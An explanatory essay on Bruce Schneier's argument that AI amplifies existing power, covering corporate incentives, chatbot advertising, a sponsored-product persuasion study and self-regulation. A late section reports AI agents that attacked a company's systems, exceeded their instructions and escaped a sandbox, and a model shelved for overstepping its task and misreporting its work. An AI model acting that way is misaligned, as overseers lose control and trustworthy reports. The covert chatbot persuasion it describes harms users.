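# Bruce Schneier on AI, Power and Corporate Control

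## Who Schneier is and why he says AI amplifies power

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security technologist who has spent three decades studying how computer systems fail, including when they are attacked. At Harvard, he lectures in public policy at the Kennedy School and is a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He also sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. More than 250,000 people read his newsletter and blog, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*.

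He wrote his latest book, *Rewiring Democracy* (MIT Press, October 2025), with Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist who began in astrophysics and now works on tools that help the public take part in lawmaking. It covers AI in election campaigns, legislatures, government administration, the courts and citizens' lives. Schneier came to the subject by widening his idea of hacking. In *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Democracy Works, he explained that he had asked in an earlier book, *A Hacker's Mind*, what it means to hack a law, a tax code or an economic system, and that democracy followed naturally. He treats democracy as an information system that converts individual preferences into a group decision. A technology that processes information differently will change how such a system works and may change who gets their way.

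Schneier's argument about AI has four steps. The first is power amplification, the claim that a technology multiplies the power its users already have, for good or ill. If that is right, the main risk of AI comes from who controls it.

Control of AI today rests mostly with a few very large companies. Schneier associates them with surveillance capitalism, the business model of making money by collecting data on people and using it to predict and influence what they do. He fears that such companies will make AI a "double agent", a product that seems to serve its user while serving its owner. He also expects them to further concentrate power, meaning wealth, technical control and political influence. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, are a possible counterweight.

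Schneier then argues that self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety and conduct rules, will not solve the problem. He wants binding law and public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run under democratic control.

Last, he holds that agendas centred on existential risk address the wrong danger. Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future, though he and Nathan Sanders also use the term more loosely. He still accepts that AI systems misbehave. He calls one form of this "genie behaviour", in which an AI completes a task in a way its prompter did not want or intend.

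### The quick and the strong

The first step in Schneier's argument predates his writing on AI. Many people had expected the internet to weaken governments and large corporations, and for a time it did seem to favour dissidents, grassroots movements, hackers and criminals. But in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013), Schneier argued that governments and corporations were winning. His explanation was that "technology magnifies power in general, but rates of adoption are different."

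How much a technology increases a group's power depends on how soon the group adopts it and how much power it already has. Outsiders, whom Schneier calls the quick, adopt it early because they have no bureaucracy to slow them down and are sometimes not held back by laws or ethics. Governments and corporations, whom he calls the strong, take longer to work out what the technology is good for, but once they do, they have more power to magnify.

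Schneier's example is Syria, where dissidents used Facebook to organise and the government, which had police and prisons, used it to identify dissidents to arrest. He gives the case one sentence and no figures, so it illustrates how the mechanism could work but does not show which side gained more.

He calls the delay before institutions catch up the "security gap". He says police took a decade to catch up with online crime. The gap grows when technology changes quickly, so he expected quick actors to keep their advantage for longer in future. But he thought traditional power was still ahead, because most people lack the technical skill to escape surveillance or censorship.

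In *The Quick vs the Strong* (2017), a commentary on Cory Doctorow's novel *Walkaway*, Schneier repeated the thesis with a weaker forecast. He wrote that trends favoured the strong because a few companies and governments had gained control over more of the internet. But he called such shifts cyclical and thought newer technologies could easily tip the balance back within another 20 years.

### From the internet to AI

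By 2023 Schneier was making the same claim about AI. *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (2023) predicts that a multinational financial corporation, not a university working for the good of humanity, will run the software that discovers new tax loopholes, and will use it for its clients. In *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), a talk to security professionals, he added a qualification that AI magnifies the power of the people who use it, "but not equally across users or applications."

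While the internet mainly magnified people's ability to find one another and coordinate, AI can do some of the work itself, so one person's command can have effects that once required a staff. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe this change along four dimensions.

Speed is the simplest of the four. AI systems that trade stocks matter because they act faster than human traders, whether or not they make better decisions. Scale means doing more of the same task at once, as when one operator runs a vast number of social media accounts. Scope is the range of tasks: AI could look for cheating on tax returns, detect fraud in applications for government services and issue fines from traffic cameras. Sophistication is the number of factors a system can weigh. Nathan Sanders, interviewed with Schneier in Schneier on Security's *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, said people can hold only five to seven ideas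 in mind at once. Programs for chess and Go already use more sophisticated strategies than people do.

All of these begin as differences of degree, but Schneier is more interested in when they become differences in kind. Everyone breaks traffic rules now and then, and the police catch few violations. If a system caught every one, people would drive very differently under the same law. Schneier also points out that suing is expensive, so a lawsuit signals that the person bringing it is serious. If AI makes suing almost free, that signal disappears and the courts have many more cases to handle.

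He offers no general threshold for a change in kind, and told his Schneier on Security interviewer that it depends on the application. That makes the idea more useful for explaining a change than for forecasting one. It also doesn't settle who benefits. In 2013 Schneier thought that outsiders got the change in kind, because they could coordinate for the first time, while institutions only got more of what they already had. With AI, those at the top may get a change in kind as well.

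### One instruction in place of many officials

Government bureaucracy is the clearest case. A newly elected leader who wants a different policy must usually pass it down through many layers of civil servants, who take time to interpret it, write procedures and apply them to individual cases. Nathan Sanders thinks this slowness has helped protect the United States against authoritarian impulses in the executive branch.

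Automation removes both the delay and the protection. If an AI model does the work of lower-level officials, the people in charge can change its instructions instead of persuading or replacing thousands of people, and every decision it makes afterward follows the new policy. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders call such a change "trivial" for an executive. Sanders sees this danger in the plans of DOGE, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, whose staff spoke of an AI-first policy in decision-making.

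Ohio is a milder example. Over five years, the state has used AI to revise its entire administrative code, deleting millions of words that officials considered outdated or redundant. Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out that the same method could remove every passage that burdens business, or every passage that protects a particular group, though they do not claim that Ohio has done this. The Ohio and DOGE cases support the claim that AI could give leaders this kind of power, but do not show how often leaders will manage to use it.

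Slow administration also does harm. Tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for disability benefits, according to Nathan Sanders. He and Schneier therefore propose letting AI approve easy claims but allowing only a human to refuse one. This would clear part of the backlog, and the AI's mistakes could only give someone a benefit they should not have had. But a leader who controls the system's instructions might be able to change that rule too.

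### Tax savings that grow with income

AI can also amplify power without changing who gives orders. For example, Schneier said in the Schneier on Security interview that AI can detect tax fraud but can also commit it, and that the amount of fraud is roughly proportional to income, so the rich benefit more.

Lawful tax advice can work the same way. In an invented example, three people earn $40,000, $400,000 and $4 million, and each pays a quarter of their income in tax. An AI adviser then saves each of them some share of that income.

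| Income | Everyone saves 2% | Richer people save a larger share (1%, 2%, 4%) | Richer people save a smaller share (2%, 1%, 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $800 | $400 | $800 |
| $400,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $4 million | $80,000 | $160,000 | $8,000 |
| Richest person's after-tax income as a multiple of the poorest's (100 before AI) | 100 | 104 | 98 |

The richest person saves the most dollars in every column. But the ratio between rich and poor stays the same if everyone saves 2%, and it shrinks if the rich save a smaller share. That could happen if the rich already employed accountants who had found most of the savings, while the poorest person had no adviser. The ratio grows only if AI saves the rich a larger share, for example because they have more kinds of income to rearrange.

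The claim that "the strong have more to magnify" doesn't imply that AI widens the relative gap in power, because multiplying everyone's power by the same number leaves their relative positions unchanged. The absolute gap can still matter, since $80,000 pays for far more lobbying than $800. Nathan Sanders goes further in an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), saying that powerful and powerless people can both benefit, but the powerful have many advantages that help them get "the most magnification."

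### Outsiders who gain

Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that AI can also help people with less power. In the 2024 US elections, congressional challengers such as Glenn Cook in Georgia and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania used AI for work that had once required a well-funded campaign, including personalised calls to voters and frequent blog posts. On the Ash Center podcast *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy* (2026), Schneier said that AI in local races should be compared with having nobody, because a city council candidate often has no staff for it to replace.

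His best example is Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer with no political experience. Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered more than 8,000 questions from voters, and came fifth of more than 50 candidates. He later won a seat in the upper house of the national legislature and founded a party, Team Mirai, which had 11 seats by mid-2026. This is a real gain for an outsider, but it is harder to say how much of it came from AI, since Anno was also a novelty and had the skills to build his own tools.

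The union cases are more mixed. The Worker's Lab, an American nonprofit, is developing AI-enabled apps that let service workers report safety violations, which uses AI directly to strengthen workers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also cite the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won writers protection against being replaced by AI and the right to use it as an aid. The writers' power came from the strike, and AI was one of the issues they bargained over.

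Schneier points to the European group Make.org, which builds tools that let large numbers of people take part in citizen assemblies, where members of the public deliberate on policy. Nathan Sanders has worked on a similar problem in Massachusetts, where legislators file about 8,000 bills a year and an ordinary advocate can hardly tell which ones matter. His project uses AI to find and explain the ones that do. He worries that political groups that refuse to use AI on principle will leave these capabilities to their opponents.

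### Does the thesis predict anything?

If AI helps both the Syrian police and Takahiro Anno, it is unclear what "amplifies existing power" rules out. Schneier sometimes states the thesis so broadly that nothing could count against it. In *Is AI a Threat to Democracy?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Digital Disruption, he said that AI will help an autocratic government suppress dissent and a democratic one do its democratic work, which is probably true but adds little to the claim that AI is useful.

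The 2013 version is more specific because it gives an order in which outsiders gain first and institutions overtake them later. AI fits that sequence poorly. Schneier attributed the open internet partly to an initial lack of commercial interest, whereas large companies have led the development of AI from early on. Governments were not especially late either. By the end of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI in federal agencies, although some were as small as a grammar checker for email. If powerful institutions start early, the outsiders' advantage should be short. But Schneier's reasoning about the security gap suggests it would last longer, because AI is changing very fast.

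One way to separate the two effects is to give people the same tool and compare their gains by initial skill. Schneier proposes this test for lawyers. He says wealth and power become more concentrated if AI mostly improves the best attorneys, while more people get access to justice if it mostly improves average ones. By his account, the direction differs between occupations. He told Digital Disruption that programming assistants seem to help better programmers more, while customer-service tools help average workers most. He gave no figures for either, and warned that the answer could change within six months or a year.

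Such comparisons measure output, but power often depends on who wins. Brazil's courts have used AI for administrative work and reduced their backlog, but lawyers have used it to file more cases. When both sides of a dispute can do more, their gains may cancel out. In 2024, Schneier raised the related worry that if a human lawyer with AI beats AI alone, the rich will get both and the poor will get only the software. A useful study would follow people who cannot afford a lawyer and check whether AI helps them win more often against opponents who can. If they file more claims but don't win a larger share of them, AI has not given them much power.

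Anno is making his software available to other parties. If Team Mirai keeps its support after larger parties adopt similar tools, an outsider will have made a lasting gain from AI, but losing that support would better fit the older pattern of the quick and the strong.

A comparison Nathan Sanders made to Jacobsen suggests a narrower thesis that does predict something. In Massachusetts, his colleagues use AI to help groups agree on policy proposals. In Dubai, the ruler has promised to use it to produce a comprehensive legislative plan. Sanders said that however good the next version of ChatGPT may be, he cannot use it to dictate the rules of a society. AI can supply labour and expertise but not legal authority or ownership, so it should narrow the gap in power where the weaker side lacked staff or skill, and widen it where the stronger side's advantage is the right to decide.

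Schneier's example of an AI physician's assistant shows how much depends on that right. Each doctor could use the software to spend more time with patients. Or the company that owns the practice could give each doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the doctors it no longer needs. In the second case, the AI amplifies the owner's power even though the doctor is the one using it. On the Ash Center podcast, Schneier suggested that the United States and France would choose differently, although the technology is the same.

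## How company incentives shape AI and concentrate power

If AI amplifies the power of whoever controls it, its effects depend largely on what those controllers want. Most of them are companies, which Schneier expects to use AI in whatever way earns the most money. His explanation of how this harms users starts with trust.

### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust* (2023), Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. People have interpersonal trust in a friend when they rely on the friend's intentions and expect good behaviour to follow. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will be reliable and predictable, even though their intentions are unknown. Asking a friend to take a package across town relies on interpersonal trust, while taking it to the post office relies on social trust.

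Morals and reputation keep friends trustworthy, but trust between strangers, or social trust, relies on laws and security technologies. An Uber passenger knows nothing about the driver, but the app tracks them both and lets each rate the other. Large societies depend on social trust because friendship can't support a worldwide delivery network or a banking system.

Schneier thinks people often make a category error by treating a company as a friend when it only provides a service. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He thinks a company behaves only as well as the law and its reputation force it to. He sees search engines and social networks as double agents already, because people use them as if they worked for the user, while their owners fill the results and feeds with paid placements.

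Schneier expected AI to make the problem worse. Chatbots use ordinary language, and people tend to treat anything that speaks their language as a person. A good personal assistant also needs to know more about its user than a search engine or an email provider does. He imagined a chatbot recommending an airline or a hotel to a traveller who couldn't tell whether it was the best deal or whether the AI company had taken a kickback. The chatbot's friendly manner would also make it easy to forget the company behind it, and the user might have no real choice but to rely on that company.

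Schneier's conclusion depends on more than the profit motive, since he trusts airlines and fast-food restaurants, which also seek profit. He trusts them because safety rules and reputation constrain them, but those constraints work when someone notices the harm. Diners usually find out that a restaurant has made them ill, but a traveller who pays $40 too much for a hotel may never learn that a better one existed. The double-agent claim is therefore most plausible where users can't detect the bias, and researchers can test whether they can.

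### From surveillance to spying

A double agent is more useful to its owner if it knows a lot about the user. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), Schneier uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy hides a microphone and reports what the person said.

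Phones, payment cards and apps have already made surveillance cheap, but spying on conversations stayed expensive because someone had to listen. If a million people each talk for an hour a day, hearing it all takes 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Governments could search messages for particular words, but that was crude and easy to evade.

AI can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page or sort millions of conversations by topic. It makes mistakes, as human listeners do, but its owner can run as many copies as they can pay for. An investigator could also use it to spy on past conversations if they were stored, asking who had discussed a protest in the last month or whether anyone had told a suspect what to do.

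Schneier expected companies to use the same ability for advertising. Google had once talked about using the content of people's Gmail messages to choose ads. He thinks Google dropped the idea because keywords revealed too little about what people wanted. He predicted that once AI could extract the meaning, some company would start mining conversations and advertisers would push the others to follow.

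### Technology problems and capitalism problems

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that people confuse the faults of AI that come from the technology with those that come from the businesses that use it. They build on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

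Their technology problems include AI systems that mix up facts, miss context or fall for simple tricks. Developers have worked hard on these and made progress. Better engineering doesn't settle their capitalism problems, which include who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether publishers lose income when AI companies use their work.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier use the example of an AI assistant for physicians, and say that market incentives will decide whether it gives patients more time with their doctors or puts doctors out of work. This explanation is too narrow, because a public hospital with a long waiting list might also use the software to give each doctor more patients, and where doctors are scarce, patients might welcome that.

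Nathan Sanders and Schneier list AI's flattery and false confidence as technology problems, but say they persist because developers choose to train models that please users. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) adds the way chatbots present themselves as persons, and regards all three as choices companies make to gain market share and profit.

The claim about personas is the easiest to accept, because a company could give its chatbot the plain manner of a search engine. Flattery, however, can arise without anyone intending it if a company trains a model on the answers that people rate highly and people like agreement. The company still chooses how much effort to put into fixing it. To show that profit explains that choice, Schneier would need evidence that companies knew of a remedy and held back to avoid losing users, but he doesn't provide any.

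### Advertising reaches the chatbots

Schneier's 2023 predictions about advertising are easier to check. By January 2026, when he and Nathan Sanders wrote *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all put ads in AI products, and OpenAI had announced it would test them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

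Meta has come closest to fulfilling the prediction about mining conversations. Since December 16, 2025, it has used what people tell its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*, Meta uses both voice and text conversations but says it leaves out sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the change before it took effect.

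OpenAI began showing ads to some American users on February 9, 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model reads the chat to suggest suitable ads, but a separate system writes the answer.

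OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says users can turn off ad personalisation, after which only the current chat and basic context such as location and language affect the choice of ads. The default may vary by region, since *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that uses past chats only if the user opts in. Free users can also remove ads by accepting fewer messages and features.

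Schneier was right that companies would mine conversations to sell advertising. But Meta and OpenAI are using what people type or say to their chatbots, whereas he had also warned about microphones that listen to people talking to one another. OpenAI says advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and not the chats.

Schneier's kickback prediction has not come true at OpenAI, if the company's account is accurate. OpenAI places ads below the answer, labels them and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. A labelled ad doesn't make ChatGPT a double agent in Schneier's sense, because the user can see whose interest the ad serves.

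But the incentive to go further is growing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reported more than 100,000 advertisers in October. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure follows a Cyber Monday spike, so it probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from ads in an ordinary month.

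Schneier also expected every company to give in, but that hasn't happened. Snyder notes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials portraying ads as a threat to honest answers. OpenAI's more expensive plans have no ads either. Competition can therefore protect some users, mainly those willing to pay.

### How well a chatbot can steer a buyer

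*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether AI models could steer people towards sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, after secretly picking a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

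The groups differed in how the system promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of correct guesses, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
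| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The share who picked one showed no statistically significant difference between the search page and a neutral chatbot, but it more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. With the labels and warning, the share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

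The models praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely tied to how they treated the other books. They attached warnings to those books or gave them short, flat descriptions. A user who sees only one conversation would find this hard to detect because it involves no false statements.

This supports Schneier's emphasis on who controls the system, since the same models behaved very differently under different instructions. It gives less support to his idea that conversation itself is the danger. The neutral chatbot had little effect on people, and Salvi and colleagues did not test a search page with equally persuasive descriptions, so their results can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of persuasive wording.

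The 61.2% figure is also weak evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's present ads, which appear outside the answer. Participants were choosing a free book in a single session, a decision that is easy to influence. When offered a dollar instead, between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no significant difference between groups. People might resist more when buying a car or choosing a pension.

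In an earlier experiment with 179 people, Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) also found that users had trouble spotting ads inside a chatbot's answers. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly, then called the practice manipulative once they learned of it. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings could therefore end up favouring a practice its users object to.

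Users have a defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. But users have to think of asking, and in the book experiment, only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported noticing any bias.

### Capturing the value of whole industries

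In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) claim that AI companies want far more than advertising revenue. They think these companies are after all the value that entire industries create. They say AI has arguably already conquered customer service and consumer sales, and they name software development, design, management and legal services among the next targets.

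As evidence of scale, Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite the roughly three-quarters of a trillion dollars that US companies are spending on data centres in 2026. The market for enterprise software is about twice as large, and the wages of the professions they list would be worth far more. But the spending reflects what companies hope to earn, and some may lose the money. Schneier and Sanders don't give market shares for AI models or cloud computing, which would be more direct evidence of concentration.

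Whether AI companies can capture an industry's value depends on what they can charge. Suppose a law firm pays $100,000 a year for contract review, and an AI system can do the work for $5,000 in computing costs. If only one company sells such a system, it could charge $90,000 and the firm would still save money. If ten companies sell equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards $5,000, and the law firm or its clients keep most of the saving. The contract reviewers lose that work in both cases, so AI can increase inequality even if no AI company becomes dominant.

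Training costs are one reason to expect few companies to sell AI models. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* put the computing cost of training one competitive model at more than $100 million. It also warned that funding start-ups would not break up the oligopoly, because Big Tech profits from the cloud.

### Open models as a counterweight

Schneier has also made the opposite forecast. In *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo (2023) predicted that open models would "wrest power from the large tech corporations". They were writing in May 2023, three months after Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers and someone leaked it. They pointed out that programmers could by then adapt an existing model on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours, with results they thought were nearly as good as those of the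 huge models.

Training a model can cost $100 million, but adapting one costs far less. Most of the open models that Schneier and Waldo listed were built on LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. Schneier and Waldo acknowledged that open-source communities are better at improving an innovation than at producing the original. So open models spread control over how people use AI, but someone with a lot of money still has to make the first version and decide to release it.

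Chinese companies have since been doing much of that. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say these companies give away smaller, cheaper models that developers can train on older chips and users can run on personal computers. Sanders and Schneier take this as proof that the American race to train ever larger models is a business decision rather than a technical requirement. Cheaper training helps newcomers, but it won't close the gap if the leading companies spend what they save on even larger models.

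Open models weaken the claim that AI companies could capture whole industries more than Schneier and Nathan Sanders admit. If a law firm can run a good enough model on its own computers, no AI company can charge it $90,000 for contract review. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that demand for data centres may fall as people move to smaller models on their own devices, and that the current boom may end like the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s. If so, the companies now spending the most could gain less power than they paid for.

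But the Chinese models that serve as a counterweight come from developers that include large technology companies, and Nathan Sanders and Schneier think Beijing may gain influence from the models' wide use. A developer can also stop publishing new versions, although it can't take back those that people have already downloaded.

Open models also do little about the power that comes from a large audience. Someone who runs a model on a laptop has no company reading the chats or selling ads beside them. But ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and a rival that downloads a free model doesn't get those users or the advertisers who want to reach them. Schneier and Waldo noted in 2023 that Facebook was originally built with PHP, a free, open-source programming language. They meant it as an example of what open software makes possible, but it also shows that a company built on free tools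 can become a giant.

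## Why he distrusts self-regulation and what he proposes instead

Competition and open models protect some users, mostly those who can pay or run their own software, but Schneier doesn't expect either to make AI companies trustworthy in general. In his 2023 talk on trust, he said the market will not supply trustworthy AI on its own, because the rewards of surveillance capitalism are too great. By trustworthy AI he means systems whose training, limits, biases and goals people understand, and which don't secretly serve someone else.

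An invented example shows why honesty may be unprofitable. Two companies sell equally useful assistants that cost $20 a month per user to run. One also earns $5 a month per user in hidden commissions for biased recommendations, so it can charge $15. If users can't detect the bias, they notice only the lower price, and the honest company loses customers.

Trust between strangers relies on law, so Schneier considers it government's job to create that trust. He wants laws that make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it, and what biases it has. He also wants safety rules, a way to detect violations, and penalties large enough to deter them.

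He thinks these laws should bind the organisations behind AI, and he criticised the European Union and other governments for trying to regulate the AIs instead. In his view an AI has no agency, so a human is always responsible for what it does, though he allowed that this might change. Regulating AIs differs less from regulating organisations than he suggests, since a safety standard for cars also binds the carmaker. The distinction matters most when a company blames its software. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2025) point out in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that Air Canada had to honour a promise made by its customer-service chatbot, and that insurers have begun to cover such liability.

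### The social media precedent

The March 2024 Schneier on Security essay *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, by Nathan Sanders and Schneier, lists five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation.

Early websites had no easy way to collect small payments, so they turned to advertising, and advertisers paid more for platforms with more data on their users. Posts spread when they made people angry enough to share them. AI makes such material cheaper to produce, and by 2023 researchers at Indiana University had found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed to run on ChatGPT. Lock-in kept people on platforms they disliked, which helped a few companies stay dominant.

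Nathan Sanders and Schneier think the biggest mistake was leaving all this unregulated. Europe offers a partial comparison, because it adopted a comprehensive privacy law almost ten years ago and the United States did not. They say American companies now work hard to limit data collection and obtain consent, but only for their EU customers. If so, the companies could have protected Americans too and chose not to.

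The comparison is weaker for lock-in. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends all use another one. Users stay with an AI assistant mainly because of the information it has built up about them, so a law that let them take this information to a competitor would solve more of the problem than it would on a social network.

### Lobbying and the arms race

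Companies could also use their wealth to keep such laws from passing. Schneier thinks the popular idea of an AI arms race with China serves this purpose. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, a Big Think interview reposted on Schneier on Security, he said American companies love the metaphor because it implies that the government should give them money and leave them unregulated. He also doesn't think AI develops like an arms race. When the Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way to build a model, it published the method, as Google's engineers often do.

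Knowledge crosses borders through publication, but two countries can read the same papers and still compete to build the strongest systems. The companies' stake in the metaphor is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false.

Nathan Sanders offered more specific evidence. Early in the second Trump term, the administration invited comments on AI policy, and OpenAI warned in a letter that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Sanders told Big Think that OpenAI's requests then appeared "verbatim" in the administration's policy, and gave the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as his example. He doesn't quote any matching passages, though, and officials may already have wanted what OpenAI requested.

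Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Congress rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that they say told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. They cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. The president thus gave the industry much of what Congress had refused it, against public opinion.

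They go too far in saying that the order "neutered" the states. Lawsuits and funding threats can discourage a legislature, but California's legislature passed at least four more AI bills in 2026. Lehane (2026) announced that September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI had endorsed all four.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also called for mandatory national safety rules and for states to keep legislating until Congress acts. He acknowledged that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks of their most advanced models, which is close to Schneier's complaint. A company may back a mild law to avoid a strict one, so the binding provisions OpenAI supports when Congress votes will be a better test of the change.

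Companies are no longer the only ones making the arms-race argument. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by late September. Trump refused, saying the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there.

### OpenAI restrains itself

The best argument for self-regulation is that a company knows its own systems and can act within days, while a legislature may take years. OpenAI acted that quickly several times in 2026.

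In July, OpenAI stopped some of its research after its AI agents attacked the systems of the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training the latest models OpenAI planned to release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the tighter security had caused great cost and delay.

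OpenAI paused training a second time in September. It had disclosed that its agents, while searching federal websites, had gone beyond their instructions, in one case by posting public information from a financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents had also escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, despite the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack. Training resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

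OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

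These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes put safety before profit. But Schneier accepts that reputation restrains companies, and this could explain both pauses, since each followed a public embarrassment. The shelved model is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests. Even so, reputation may have mattered there too, since customers would soon have noticed a programming assistant that overstepped its instructions and misreported its work.

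OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to fix these faults. It would have much less reason to fix a chatbot that steered users towards profitable products without their noticing. Schneier worries most about harms of that kind, and the pauses are weak evidence of how a company would handle them.

They also leave OpenAI to judge itself. Under the framework it adopted in 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause, which could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

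The repeated sandbox escape shows the practical problem with self-regulation. OpenAI restarted work because it thought its safeguards were good enough, and within weeks its agents had got past them. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would not have had to worry about a delayed product launch.

OpenAI has taken some steps towards outside checks. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue.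 Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

One company's restraint also does not stop its competitors. Altman talked to staff in September about a joint voluntary pause, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with other laboratories might be difficult. A deal among competitors to hold back products could also conflict with the antitrust law that Schneier wants to strengthen. A legal requirement would avoid both problems, at least within one country.

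### Rules, penalties and the right to leave

Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the law to regulate what people do with AI, rather than set rules for models above a certain number of parameters or amount of training computation. DeepSeek showed that developers can achieve a lot with fewer resources, so a fixed threshold may soon miss capable models.

The US Federal Election Commission, for example, treats it as fraud when a candidate hires an actor to impersonate an opponent, and it decided that an AI-generated fake is no different. The rule works for models of any size, and legislators don't have to update it when the technology improves.

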